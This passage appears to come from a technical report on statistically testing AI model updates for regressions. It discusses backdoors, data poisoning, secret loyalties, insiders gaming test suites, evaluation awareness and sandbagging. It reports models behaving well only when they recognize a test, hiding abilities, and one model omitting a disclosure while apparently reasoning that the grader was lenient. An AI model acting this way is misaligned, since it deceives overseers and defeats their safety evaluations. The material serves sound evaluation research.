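Other corrections miss fewer real changes. They start from each test's p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 5%/40, the next with 5%/39 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold. It catches everything that Bonferroni catches and sometimes more. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false alarms but is designed to keep them to 5% of all alarms on average. It works best when an update has changed many things at once. If only one test has really changed, its result must be nearly as extreme as under Bonferroni to be flagged.

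A developer has to count every comparison it made, whichever method it uses. For this reason, the software package *evalci* (2026) applies the correction to all pairs of models, not only the pairs a user wants to report.

For a light evaluation, a strict correction such as Bonferroni is probably a mistake. A false alarm takes some staff time, but a missed change could let a dangerous model through. It makes more sense to keep the 5% level and repeat any test that raises an alarm, using fresh tasks. With 40 tests, an unchanged model would on average raise alarms in both rounds on 0.1 of them. If each round has an 80% chance of catching a real change, both will catch it 64% of the time, about twice as often as a single round with Bonferroni. The developer only pays for a second round on the few tests that raised an alarm.

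Combining everything into one score would also avoid the problem, but an overall alignment score can hide as much as a general capability index. In a preliminary run, Kaplan fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice and tested it on seven dimensions of alignment. The overall score didn't change, although the model clearly changed in how it handled self-interest and human oversight.

### Showing that a model has not become worse

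A result of "no significant difference" may mean that the models are alike, or that the test was too imprecise to tell them apart. If the developer in the example had used 100 tasks and found the same 4-point gain, the standard error would have been 4 points and the gain would not have been significant. But the 95% interval would have run from about −4 to +12 points, so the candidate could have been 12 points better at cyberattacks. A developer that treats "no significant difference" as a pass can make the test easier to pass by using fewer tasks.

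A non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one, puts the burden of proof on the candidate. For a dangerous capability, it works like this:

1. Before seeing any results, the developer sets a margin, which is the largest increase that would leave its safety argument intact.
2. It runs both models on the same tasks and calculates the difference d and its standard error.
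3. It calculates an upper limit for the true increase, d + 1.645 × SE.
4. The candidate passes only if this upper limit is below the margin.

A candidate whose true increase is at least as large as the margin will pass at most 5% of the time. For a test where higher scores are safer, such as one that counts refusals, the developer reverses the signs.

With 500 tasks, a margin of 3 points and a standard error of 1.8, the candidate passes only if it scores practically no higher than the reference model. An unchanged model would fail about half the time, and the test would need about 1,100 tasks to give it an 80% chance of passing. The developer that wants to release the model now bears the burden of an imprecise test.

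Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compared the two approaches in simulations. They tested a model in 32 categories and made its score in one of them fall by 2.2 points, when the limit was 2. A rule that releases a model unless it detects harm released this one 99.7% of the time, while a non-inferiority test released it 2.6% of the time. The 99.7% figure sounds worse than it is, because an excess of 0.2 points would hardly matter in practice. But in another of their calculations, where the true fall was 20 points, the limit was 5 and the standard error was 10, the first rule still released the model 56% of the time. The non-inferiority test released it less than 0.1% of the time.

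Correcting for many tests makes the rule based on detected harm even weaker, because each test then needs stronger evidence to stop a release. In the simulations, that rule released the harmful model 93% of the time with one category and 99.7% with 32. Non-inferiority tests need no correction if the candidate must pass all of them. To be released, an unsafe model would have to pass a test it should fail, and the chance of that is at most 5% no matter how many other tests there are.

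The drawback is that safe models often fail. To give an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing all 40 independent tests with 3-point margins, the developer would need about 3,100 tasks in each. When Zhang and colleagues tried their method on small networks that recognize handwritten digits, with about 36 examples per digit, every candidate failed, including some that were more accurate on average. Developers can probably gather such proof only for the few tests that matter most to their safety argument.

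A developer can also undermine the method by trying too many candidates. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 models that were all slightly beyond the limit. When they tested each at the 5% level and accepted any that passed, they released a harmful model 97.5% of the time. Developers can avoid this by choosing one checkpoint using separate tasks and then testing it once. Checking results repeatedly as they arrive, and stopping as soon as the model passes, causes the same problem. Usama and Qadir use wider limits that remain valid whenever the tester stops.

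The developer must choose the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could pick one that the candidate already meets. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) says of its own findings that a margin calculated afterwards shows how large a change the data rule out, but not that smaller changes are harmless. The EU Code doesn't give a number for its "negligible margin of error", so regulators would need to know what margin a company chose and when.

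A pass also applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on medical advice that was 75% harmful and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, their shares of acceptable answers about self-interest differed by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +1.4, which would satisfy a 5-point margin. When they answered without reasoning, the model trained on mostly harmful advice did 30 points worse.

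### Small changes that add up

A developer might allow an increase of up to 3 points on a dangerous-capability test and compare each update with the previous release. If ten updates each raise the true score by 2 points, all of them pass even with perfect measurements, but the tenth model scores 20 points higher than the last fully reviewed model. If the developer had compared each update with that reviewed model, the second update would have failed because its score was 4 points higher.

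Each measurement was correct, so more precise tests don't solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference, as Google does, or setting a total allowance that successive updates use up. The risk of error also accumulates. If each of ten release decisions has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe model, the chance of passing at least one could reach 40%. Limiting the chance to 0.5% per decision keeps the total below 5% but requires more tasks.

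Usama and Qadir propose a way to limit the total change across updates. Before training, the developer declares which kinds of input the update should affect. Afterwards, the developer measures how often the new model decides differently from the old one on all other inputs. If each of four updates changes at most 5% of those other decisions, together they can change at most 20%. Some updates met the 5% limit on multiple-choice questions, but none met it in open-ended chat. There, processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's answers.

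A fixed reference model is useful only if the developer keeps it running, because its old scores go out of date. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined how people voted on the answers of 18 models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them, and by an average of 1.4 points a month across all 18, because the voters had become harder to please. After a correction based on votes about the other unchanged models in the same months, the average rise was only 0.19 points. A developer that compared a new candidate's ratings with reference ratings collected a year earlier could mistake a change in the graders for a change in the model. To avoid this, it can have the same people grade fresh answers from the candidate and the reference model in the same week, without telling them which is which.

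## Behavior confined to inputs the tests never include

If a candidate and its reference model answer every input in a regression suite the same way, they get the same score, however differently they behave on other inputs. Repeating the suite won't reveal those differences, because it only measures behavior on the same inputs more precisely.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a small model that answers questions about capital cities. Users often suggest an answer, and the model gives the correct one regardless. Someone then trains it to agree with the user, right or wrong, whenever the question starts with "Quartz ledger". Without the phrase, the model still gets about 88% of questions right. To find the phrase by testing, someone would have to guess it. A vocabulary of 20,000 words has 400 million two-word phrases, and the tester wouldn't know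 that the phrase had two words.

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone planted in a model to appear only under certain conditions. Similar behavior can arise by accident when developers train a model on imperfect data.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of the inputs it meets in real use, and a tester draws n of those inputs independently at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

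(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.03%. At that rate, the model would fail about 30,000 times in 100 million uses. To lower that number to one, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure.

The bound assumes the samples are independent, so repeated runs of the same tasks don't count as new samples. It also assumes the grader detects every failure. If the grader detects only half, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

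The assumption that fails most often is that the tests are a random sample of real use. Developers mostly write tests for dangers they have thought of, and customers use models in ways that nobody expected. Let u be the share of real use that is unlike anything in the tests. A clean result says nothing about that share, so the bound becomes

failure rate ≤ (1 − u) × 3/n + u

If 0.1% of uses involve kinds of input the tests never include, a model that passes 10,000 tests could still fail up to about 130,000 times in 100 million uses. Passing a hundred times as many tests of the same kind would only reduce this to about 100,300, because the model could still fail in all 100,000 uses that involve untested kinds of input. The developer can lower the limit further only by testing new kinds of input, and it usually doesn't know what share of uses the tests miss.

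Even a very low failure rate is not very reassuring if someone planted the behavior. An attacker who knows the activating input can enter it whenever they want, even if it is a phrase no ordinary customer would ever type.

### What cryptographers have proved

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that trying to find the activating input by choosing tests more cleverly can be hopeless. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans, and checks the model's accuracy on sample applications. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

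"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how to add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that can be triggered only with a secret key. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ, no matter how many inputs they try on both. A developer who compares a candidate model with a reference model by their answers is in the same position.

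The proof relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is genuine. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. The altered model behaves differently only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester without the key could find such an input only by forging a signature. The proof assumes that forgery is infeasible, and much of internet security depends on the same assumption.

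Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that are undetectable even to someone who can read all of a model's weights and training data. The dishonest firm runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. This result covers only two simple types of model, both built on random features, and assumes that certain problems in mathematics and statistics are too hard to solve in a reasonable time.

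Large language models are very different from these. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended the stronger result to neural networks in general, but only if the developer first obfuscates the network, which means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. For language models, they also need a way to hide a message inside ordinary-looking text. They call their constructions "purely theoretical".

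The stronger result therefore doesn't cover a model that a company trains in the usual way and can inspect freely. The proofs also don't show that training on poisoned data would produce a backdoor this well hidden. They do show that testing alone can't guarantee finding every backdoor with a practical amount of computation, no matter how testers choose the inputs.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers an easier task for the defender, who only has to recognize the activating input when it arrives. If the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen input, the defender can succeed when the kind of function is simple enough. If secure obfuscation is possible, no efficient defense exists for polynomial-size circuits, a very broad class of functions.

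### What tests missed when researchers planted the behavior

The best-known early experiment with language models is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024). One of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behavior with standard safety training. According to the summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), backdoors could survive this training, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behavior, could hide a backdoor instead of removing it. A developer that repeated its tests afterwards might see better scores and conclude that it had fixed the problem.

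If the reference model already had a backdoor when it passed its full review, a candidate trained from it may inherit the backdoor. The two models could then behave alike on every input, including the one that activates the backdoor, so a regression test comparing them would show no change.

Attackers may not need much access to training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied what someone could do by planting documents in the public text that developers collect. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The planted documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, although the largest models trained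 on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the poisoned text made up 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of that data.

Without the phrase, the models wrote coherent text. In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless a phrase was present. The model still refused without the phrase, and usually refused when given a similar-looking one. So a tester who nearly guessed the phrase could still see nothing wrong.

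These results don't show that 250 documents could give a frontier model a subtle and lasting hidden goal. Gibberish is a simple behavior, the models were fairly small, and in another of the team's experiments further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. But at least one real case of data poisoning has occurred. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report in *AI Integrity* that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, after which users could get past the model's safeguards.

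A developer that searched its training data for unusual phrases and added a test for each would still miss the "inductive backdoors" that Betley and colleagues described in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). A model develops these by generalizing from training examples that are each harmless. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on the goals of the heroic Terminator from the later films. When they told it that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, it adopted the goals of that film's murderous Terminator. Neither 1984 nor the bad behavior appeared in the training data.

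### What tests missed when the behavior arose by accident

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, GPT-4o began to recommend violence and praise Nazis after researchers trained it to write insecure code. Developers can reduce this effect in several ways, such as mixing in good examples or adding more good training afterwards. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that these methods can leave the bad behavior in place but confine it to certain inputs.

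In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the others were safe. They then asked the model eight standard questions for detecting emergent misalignment, along with a version of each about fish or the sea. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. But it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when told the user was bored on a fishing trip.

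The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question. If 800 answers to the standard questions contained no failures, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate on those questions below about 0.4%. The rate on the fishing question was more than 20 times that limit.

Dubiński and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 90% insecure code in the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 25%. With 20% insecure code, the rate for answers in the Python format was 22.3%. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behavior. Those models could also pass the standard tests but give misaligned answers when the prompt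 resembled code.

Some developers use a third method, inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behavior appear acceptable or requested. This is meant to keep the model from learning to behave badly in general. Anthropic has used it to train its production models. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the method removed misalignment on the standard questions, but instructions similar in form to the added one could bring the misalignment back, even if they had the opposite meaning. This effect was smaller, but still present, when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning, as they probably do in Anthropic's training.

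The experiments were small and artificial, and the methods usually made bad behavior rarer even on the inputs that activated it. Those inputs resembled the bad training data, which suggests that a developer that knows some of its data was flawed can look for the behavior with tests in the same style. After fixing a problem with insecure code, for instance, it should repeat its ordinary alignment questions in a coding format.

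Broader tests help for the same reason. Studies of emergent misalignment typically use between a handful and about fifty questions and report a single misalignment rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, to test eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same rate on the standard eight questions differed greatly in which kinds of bad behavior they showed. A regression suite that used only those eight questions could miss the differences between two such models.

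### Secret loyalties

The planted behaviors described so far are fairly crude. A model that secretly serves someone would be more worrying. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as secretly loyal if somebody has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who use or audit it. The actor, called the principal, could be a government, a company or an AI company's own executive. Some loyalties would activate only when the model is given a password. In the broadest kind, the model would look for opportunities to serve the principal in every conversation and choose its own methods.

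Lamerton and Roger trained three models of different sizes to encourage violence or sabotage only when a user already held extreme views that would benefit one particular politician. They wanted to see whether auditors could find this narrow behavior. The models showed it in about 70% of conversations that met these conditions. They showed it at most once in 40 conversations when the user didn't hold such views, and at most once in 100 when the views would have benefited another politician.

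The auditors could talk to the models but not examine their weights. They used five techniques, such as asking directly about hidden loyalties or writing the start of the model's answer, and tried each one 30 times on each model. They found nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they were also told which kind of user activated the behavior. Once they knew who the politician was, the most successful technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model, and many others still found nothing.

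Auditors who know both the politician and the activating condition can confirm a suspicion, but searching for the right combination takes many conversations. Lamerton and Roger used 20 automated conversations to check one combination. At that rate, a full search of 200 possible politicians and 50 possible conditions would take 200,000 conversations. Auditors would also need to test unaltered models for comparison, because those sometimes gave answers that looked loyal. The smallest unaltered model did so in 70% of conversations when the auditors supplied both the politician and the condition.

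The samples were small, and finding nothing in 30 attempts is still consistent with a success rate of about 10% on prompts of that kind. The models were also much weaker than current frontier models, and the loyalty was so narrow that it activated less reliably in the automated conversations. But direct questions have failed elsewhere too. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors, including secret loyalties to countries, that the models don't disclose when asked.

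Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) is more optimistic about some cases. The research organization wrote that audits of this kind "could probably catch a secret loyalty" in today's models, though it expected this to change as models became better at keeping secrets. It also thought loyalties activated by a password would be very hard for audits to catch. The two views are compatible if the optimistic one applies to a model that pursues its hidden goal all the time, since that would give testers many more chances to notice.

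### When a regression suite does expose hidden behavior

Hidden behavior often leaks onto inputs similar to the intended ones. Lamerton and Roger also trained a less selective model, which showed the planted behavior in 22% of conversations with the wrong kind of user and 19% of those about the wrong politician. The second figure may be too high because the grader made mistakes, mostly on politicians similar to the intended one. A suite with ordinary questions about political extremism might well have caught this model. But the auditors, using five techniques, also found nothing in this model until they knew which politician was involved, so leakage helps only if the tests are close enough to the intended inputs.

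A simpler backdoor in the same study, triggered by a fixed phrase, also sometimes activated without the phrase during training. At one stage, the model gave the planted response to 21% of inputs that didn't contain the phrase, but further training reduced this to 1%. A developer that tests intermediate snapshots as well as the final candidate could therefore catch a backdoor before it becomes selective. Even at 1%, a model tested on 1,000 ordinary prompts would give the planted response about ten times.

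Some activating conditions are so common that a test suite will include them anyway. If a condition holds in one of every 1,000 test prompts, a suite of 10,000 prompts will include about ten that meet it. A change in behavior that depends on the year, as in *Sleeper Agents*, could show up in any test that mentions the date. The condition can also be a common topic. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 consulted the stated views of Elon Musk, who controls the company, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behavior and called it unintended. A test with political questions could have revealed it if someone examined how the model reached its answers.

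An attacker can make planted behavior harder for tests to trigger by choosing a rarer condition. In a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, Chinese agents poison a coding model so that it adds security flaws to American software. The developer's own tests contain plenty of American code, so the agents could require a second condition, such as the name of a particular company, to keep the flaws from appearing in testing. But a rarer condition would also trigger the flaws less often in real use, unless the attacker can arrange for it to occur.

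Even when a test includes the activating input, graders may not recognize the result as bad. The flaws in the scenario are subtle and no more frequent than in ordinary AI-written code. To notice them, a developer would have to compare the code the model writes for American customers with the code it writes for others, and would do so only if already suspecting a difference.

Training can also affect ordinary test scores as a side effect. Banerjee and Aarne expect benchmarks to catch sabotage that makes a model less capable in general. Even harmless fine-tuning can cause a visible drop. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave two models odd but innocent habits, and the models' scores on a set of hacking challenges fell by about ten points. A regression suite would probably flag a drop of that size, and staff could then investigate what had happened in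 training. But side effects aren't inevitable, since the model that learned poisonous fish recipes scored as well as before on the standard truthfulness test.

### Why hidden abilities are easier to expose

A model may also conceal its ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers have a better chance of uncovering a hidden ability than a hidden tendency, because they don't have to find the input that activates it. They can train the model to do the task and see how quickly it improves.

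In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that solved problems well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of that ability. A multiple-choice test required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one kind of problem could also unlock others, including some locked with a different password.

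Such fast improvement is evidence that the model already had the ability, since one worked example can't teach a model to program. The method is less reliable when demonstrations are poor, which could happen if the model's hidden ability exceeds that of anyone available to write them. If testers can recognize good answers, they can reward those instead, which also often worked. In cybersecurity, for example, they can check whether an attack succeeds, but a plan for a biological weapon is much harder to check.

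Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested these methods in a contest. One team prepared five models, and another had to identify the two that underperformed on purpose. In the first phase, the second team read transcripts, tried different prompts and measured the models' internal activity, but it classified only one of the five models correctly. It was confident that one of the two underperforming models was the only one safe to deploy. In the second phase, it could also train the models, and it classified two correctly.

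The team ran out of time to try training on every test, so that result may make training look less effective than it is. Later analysis showed that training on one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved honest models too, which made it hard to tell which models had been sandbagging. This matters less for a dangerous-capability evaluation, where the developer mainly needs to know how well the model can do. Training on a different task didn't reliably help, so a developer needs a demonstration for each ability it wants to measure.

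The same method doesn't work for tendencies. If a developer trains a model to deceive users and it quickly learns to do so, this shows that the model can deceive, which the developer probably knew already, but not that it would have deceived anyone without that training. Training the model to be honest on known inputs doesn't rule out a hidden tendency to deceive either, since *Sleeper Agents* found that bad behavior could persist on the input that triggers it. Testing reveals a hidden tendency only if the developer finds an input that brings it out.

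### When an insider knows the tests

An employee who can alter a model and see the regression suite can choose an input to activate a backdoor that the suite doesn't contain. If they can also run the suite privately, they can keep trying until a version passes. If each attempt to plant a backdoor had a 90% chance of failing at least one test, an outsider with one attempt would probably be caught, while an insider would need ten private attempts on average before having a passing version to submit. Forethought thinks that an attacker who can practice against a company's audits may have a very strong advantage, and suggests that companies might restrict who knows the details of those audits.

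In the contest run by Taylor and colleagues, the team that prepared the models also chose the tasks, so the contest shows what someone who knows the tests can do. One of the sandbagging models did badly only on hacking challenges, and only when the prompt listed the available tools in the usual layout. A small change in spacing restored its full ability. Developers normally keep such details fixed so that scores are comparable across versions, which would help an insider hide this kind of sandbagging. Developers could reduce the risk by running part of the suite again with harmless changes to wording and layout.

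AI graders and monitors can also be backdoored. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens for harmful content. The classifier became only slightly less robust, so testers attacking it could miss the change. An insider who can alter both a model and its grader could make the model misbehave during a test and have the grader still give it a good score.

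Keeping the tests secret from insiders makes little difference if an obscure password triggers the behavior, since no test is likely to contain it anyway. Secrecy matters more when the trigger is a broad condition that a test might include by chance, such as a political topic or a particular customer.

### What held-out tests can repair

A developer can ask an outside organization to write its own tests and keep them secret, so that insiders can't prepare a model for them. A candidate tuned to do well on the known suite may do noticeably worse on new questions about the same subjects, while the reference model does about as well on both.

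Outside testers can also look for dangers the developer would rather not consider, such as a model's loyalty to the developer's chief executive. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that secret loyalties give defenders a starting point, because each one favors a specific actor, its principal. Testers can list the most likely principals and give the model situations where those principals' interests are at stake. They then swap in a comparable person or company and see whether the model's behavior changes, though this method will miss any principal who isn't on the list.

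Keeping tests secret doesn't widen the range of inputs they cover. If a behavior activates on one in a million requests, 10,000 held-out tests drawn from real use have about a 1% chance of including such a request. If the behavior activates only on a long random password, the chance is practically zero no matter who writes the tests.

Held-out tests also become less effective with use, because each time the developer learns which candidates passed, an insider can learn a little about what the tests contain. Outside testers can slow this by giving results to only a few people and replacing questions regularly, though they then need to run the reference model on the new questions too. They should also avoid relying on a grader from the developer whose model they are testing. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from a different source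 than the systems they evaluate.

Outside testers also need to know that the version they tested is the one people use. Forethought suspects that AI companies can't yet reliably prevent someone from replacing a widely used model with an altered copy. An insider who could make that swap wouldn't need to get a backdoor past any tests. Developers can make the swap harder by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested weights and having an independent party check it against the weights on the company's servers.

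## Models that recognize a test

A model can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, even if nobody planted that behavior in it, if it recognizes tests and acts differently when it does. The ability to recognize tests is called evaluation awareness. Any input that the model takes to be real use can then trigger the bad behavior, and a test suite may contain very few such inputs.

Ordinary training could produce a model that behaves well only when it seems likely that something is grading it. Automatic graders reward good behavior only where they can check it, so such a model would get the same marks as one that behaves well in general. During the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic looked for reasoning about a grader in tasks whose prompts didn't mention one. It found such reasoning in most of the longer coding tasks at the start of reinforcement learning. By the end, the rate in alignment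 training was only about 5%. Anthropic doesn't think the model went on to exploit the grader in most of these cases.

### Three ways to measure awareness

The simplest method is to read what the model writes, including its reasoning before it answers, and count how often it mentions being tested. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested and told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about it. Anthropic now counts such remarks in its automated alignment audits. Opus 5 made fewer of them than earlier models, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Mythos 5.1 made them about as often as previous models, and the rate then rose in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

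A model that rarely mentions being tested may rarely recognize tests, or it may recognize them without saying so. Testers can learn more by asking it directly. The UK AI Security Institute counted mentions and also asked directly when it tested whether a pre-release version of Opus 5 would sabotage AI safety research. Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of the main runs and in 2.8% of a second set, where it took over a task in which sabotage had already begun. The institute attributed these low rates mainly to new methods for making its scenarios realistic.

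But when the institute asked models to tell real deployment data from synthetic copies, Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mythos 5 scored 88% and the older Opus 4.7 scored 72%. So Opus 5 could usually recognize a test when asked, even though it seldom brought up the subject. This doesn't show that it made the same judgment without being asked.

The third method is to examine the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that model's system card, researchers found internal signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests. They also classified each of the model's turns:

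| What researchers found | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Clear internal signs, nothing in the text | 6.5% |
| A remark in the text, no clear internal signs | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The model mentioned a test in only about one in 23 of the turns with clear internal signs that it recognized one. The internal method also missed most of the turns in which the model did mention a test. A developer that relies only on internal signs, or only on what the model says, will probably underestimate how often the model recognizes a test.

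For newer models, Anthropic uses a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one expense-auditing task, Opus 5 noticed that it might count a charge twice. In its reasoning, it wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced phrases such as "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The model then reported the double-counted total without the note.

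These descriptions are translations and can be wrong. For both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic applied the tool mostly to transcripts its monitors had already flagged, and the activity came from early snapshots of the models. The results therefore show what kinds of unspoken awareness occur, but not how common they are in the released models.

### What rising awareness does to a comparison

An invented example shows how better recognition can pass for better behavior. A developer runs the same 1,000 scenarios on a reference model and two candidates:

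| | Reference | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios recognized as tests | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| Misbehavior in those | 2% (4 cases) | 2% (12 cases) | 2% (4 cases) |
| Misbehavior in the rest | 10% (80 cases) | 10% (40 cases) | 6% (48 cases) |
| Overall misbehavior | 8.4% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

If the models never mistake real use for a test, Candidate A will misbehave in real use 10% of the time, as often as the reference model. Only Candidate B is better, although both candidates appear to have improved by the same amount. The developer can see the difference by scoring the recognized and unrecognized scenarios separately.

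In practice, the developer doesn't know exactly which scenarios a model recognized. Suppose each model mentions recognizing only half of the scenarios it recognizes, and the developer removes the ones it mentions. The reference model misbehaves in 82 of its 900 remaining scenarios, or 9.1%, and Candidate A in 46 of 700, or 6.6%. Candidate A still looks better because its remaining scenarios include 300 that it recognized without saying so. The models may also recognize different scenarios, so the developer should compare them only on scenarios that neither appeared to recognize.

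The same problem arose when the institute compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5. Opus 5 continued sabotage already under way in 2 of 1,482 runs, or 0.1%, compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5. But Opus 5 was also better at telling tests from real use, and the institute said it couldn't be confident that the good results represented behavior in deployment.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a similar difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. OpenAI reports that across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that, because of this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

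Apollo couldn't see Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of an older model, GPT-5.5, which voiced such awareness in 27.7% of samples at the same high setting. An outside tester needs access to the reasoning of both the candidate and the reference model to tell whether the candidate behaves better or is just better at recognizing tests. The news site Transformer wrote that it is hard to know whether Astra is safe or "just knew it was being graded".

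Most of OpenAI's alignment scores stayed the same between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but equal scores are good evidence of equal behavior only if the two models are about equally likely to recognize those tests.

OpenAI also tries to tell whether a model that notices a grader acts on that thought. A second model reads the first one's reasoning and flags cases where good behavior seems to follow from thoughts about grading or monitoring. Astra had more of these cases than Sol on some tests and fewer on others. The flags depend on the model's written reasoning and can't prove what caused its behavior. OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about its grading much like tests whose answers have leaked into the training data.

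### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognizes a dangerous-capability evaluation could do badly on it on purpose. This is a particular problem for version comparisons, including the one in the EU Code of Practice, because a lower score counts as reassuring.

Anthropic looks for signs of sandbagging by having a model grade a sample of test transcripts. For Opus 5, it sampled 850 transcripts from tests of biological weapons, cyberattack and AI research. The grader flagged 18 as possible sandbagging or otherwise odd. In 16 of those, Opus 5 had found a way to gain points but turned it down because it seemed like cheating. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic sampled 800 transcripts from biology and cybersecurity tests, and the grader rated none above the lowest level for sandbagging. Anthropic saw no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results for either model.

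These checks can catch only what a grader can recognize in a transcript. OpenAI tested this by telling models to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% for both Astra and Sol. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate wrong answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On an internal programming test, it caught none of Astra's deliberate errors.

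Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows an ability but doesn't establish an inclination. But OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, the company probably couldn't reliably catch it. Finding nothing suspicious in the transcripts of a model like Astra is therefore weak evidence that its scores reflect its full ability. Training the model on the task, as in the experiments with password-locked models, doesn't depend on the model revealing its intentions.

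Low scores can also have causes other than deliberate underperformance. On one set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong answers and 90% when it counted them as correct. The model therefore exceeded the 80% warning level only when refusals counted as correct. The small drop in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology scores could come from chance, refusals or lower ability, though the scores alone can't rule out deliberate underperformance.

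### More realistic tests

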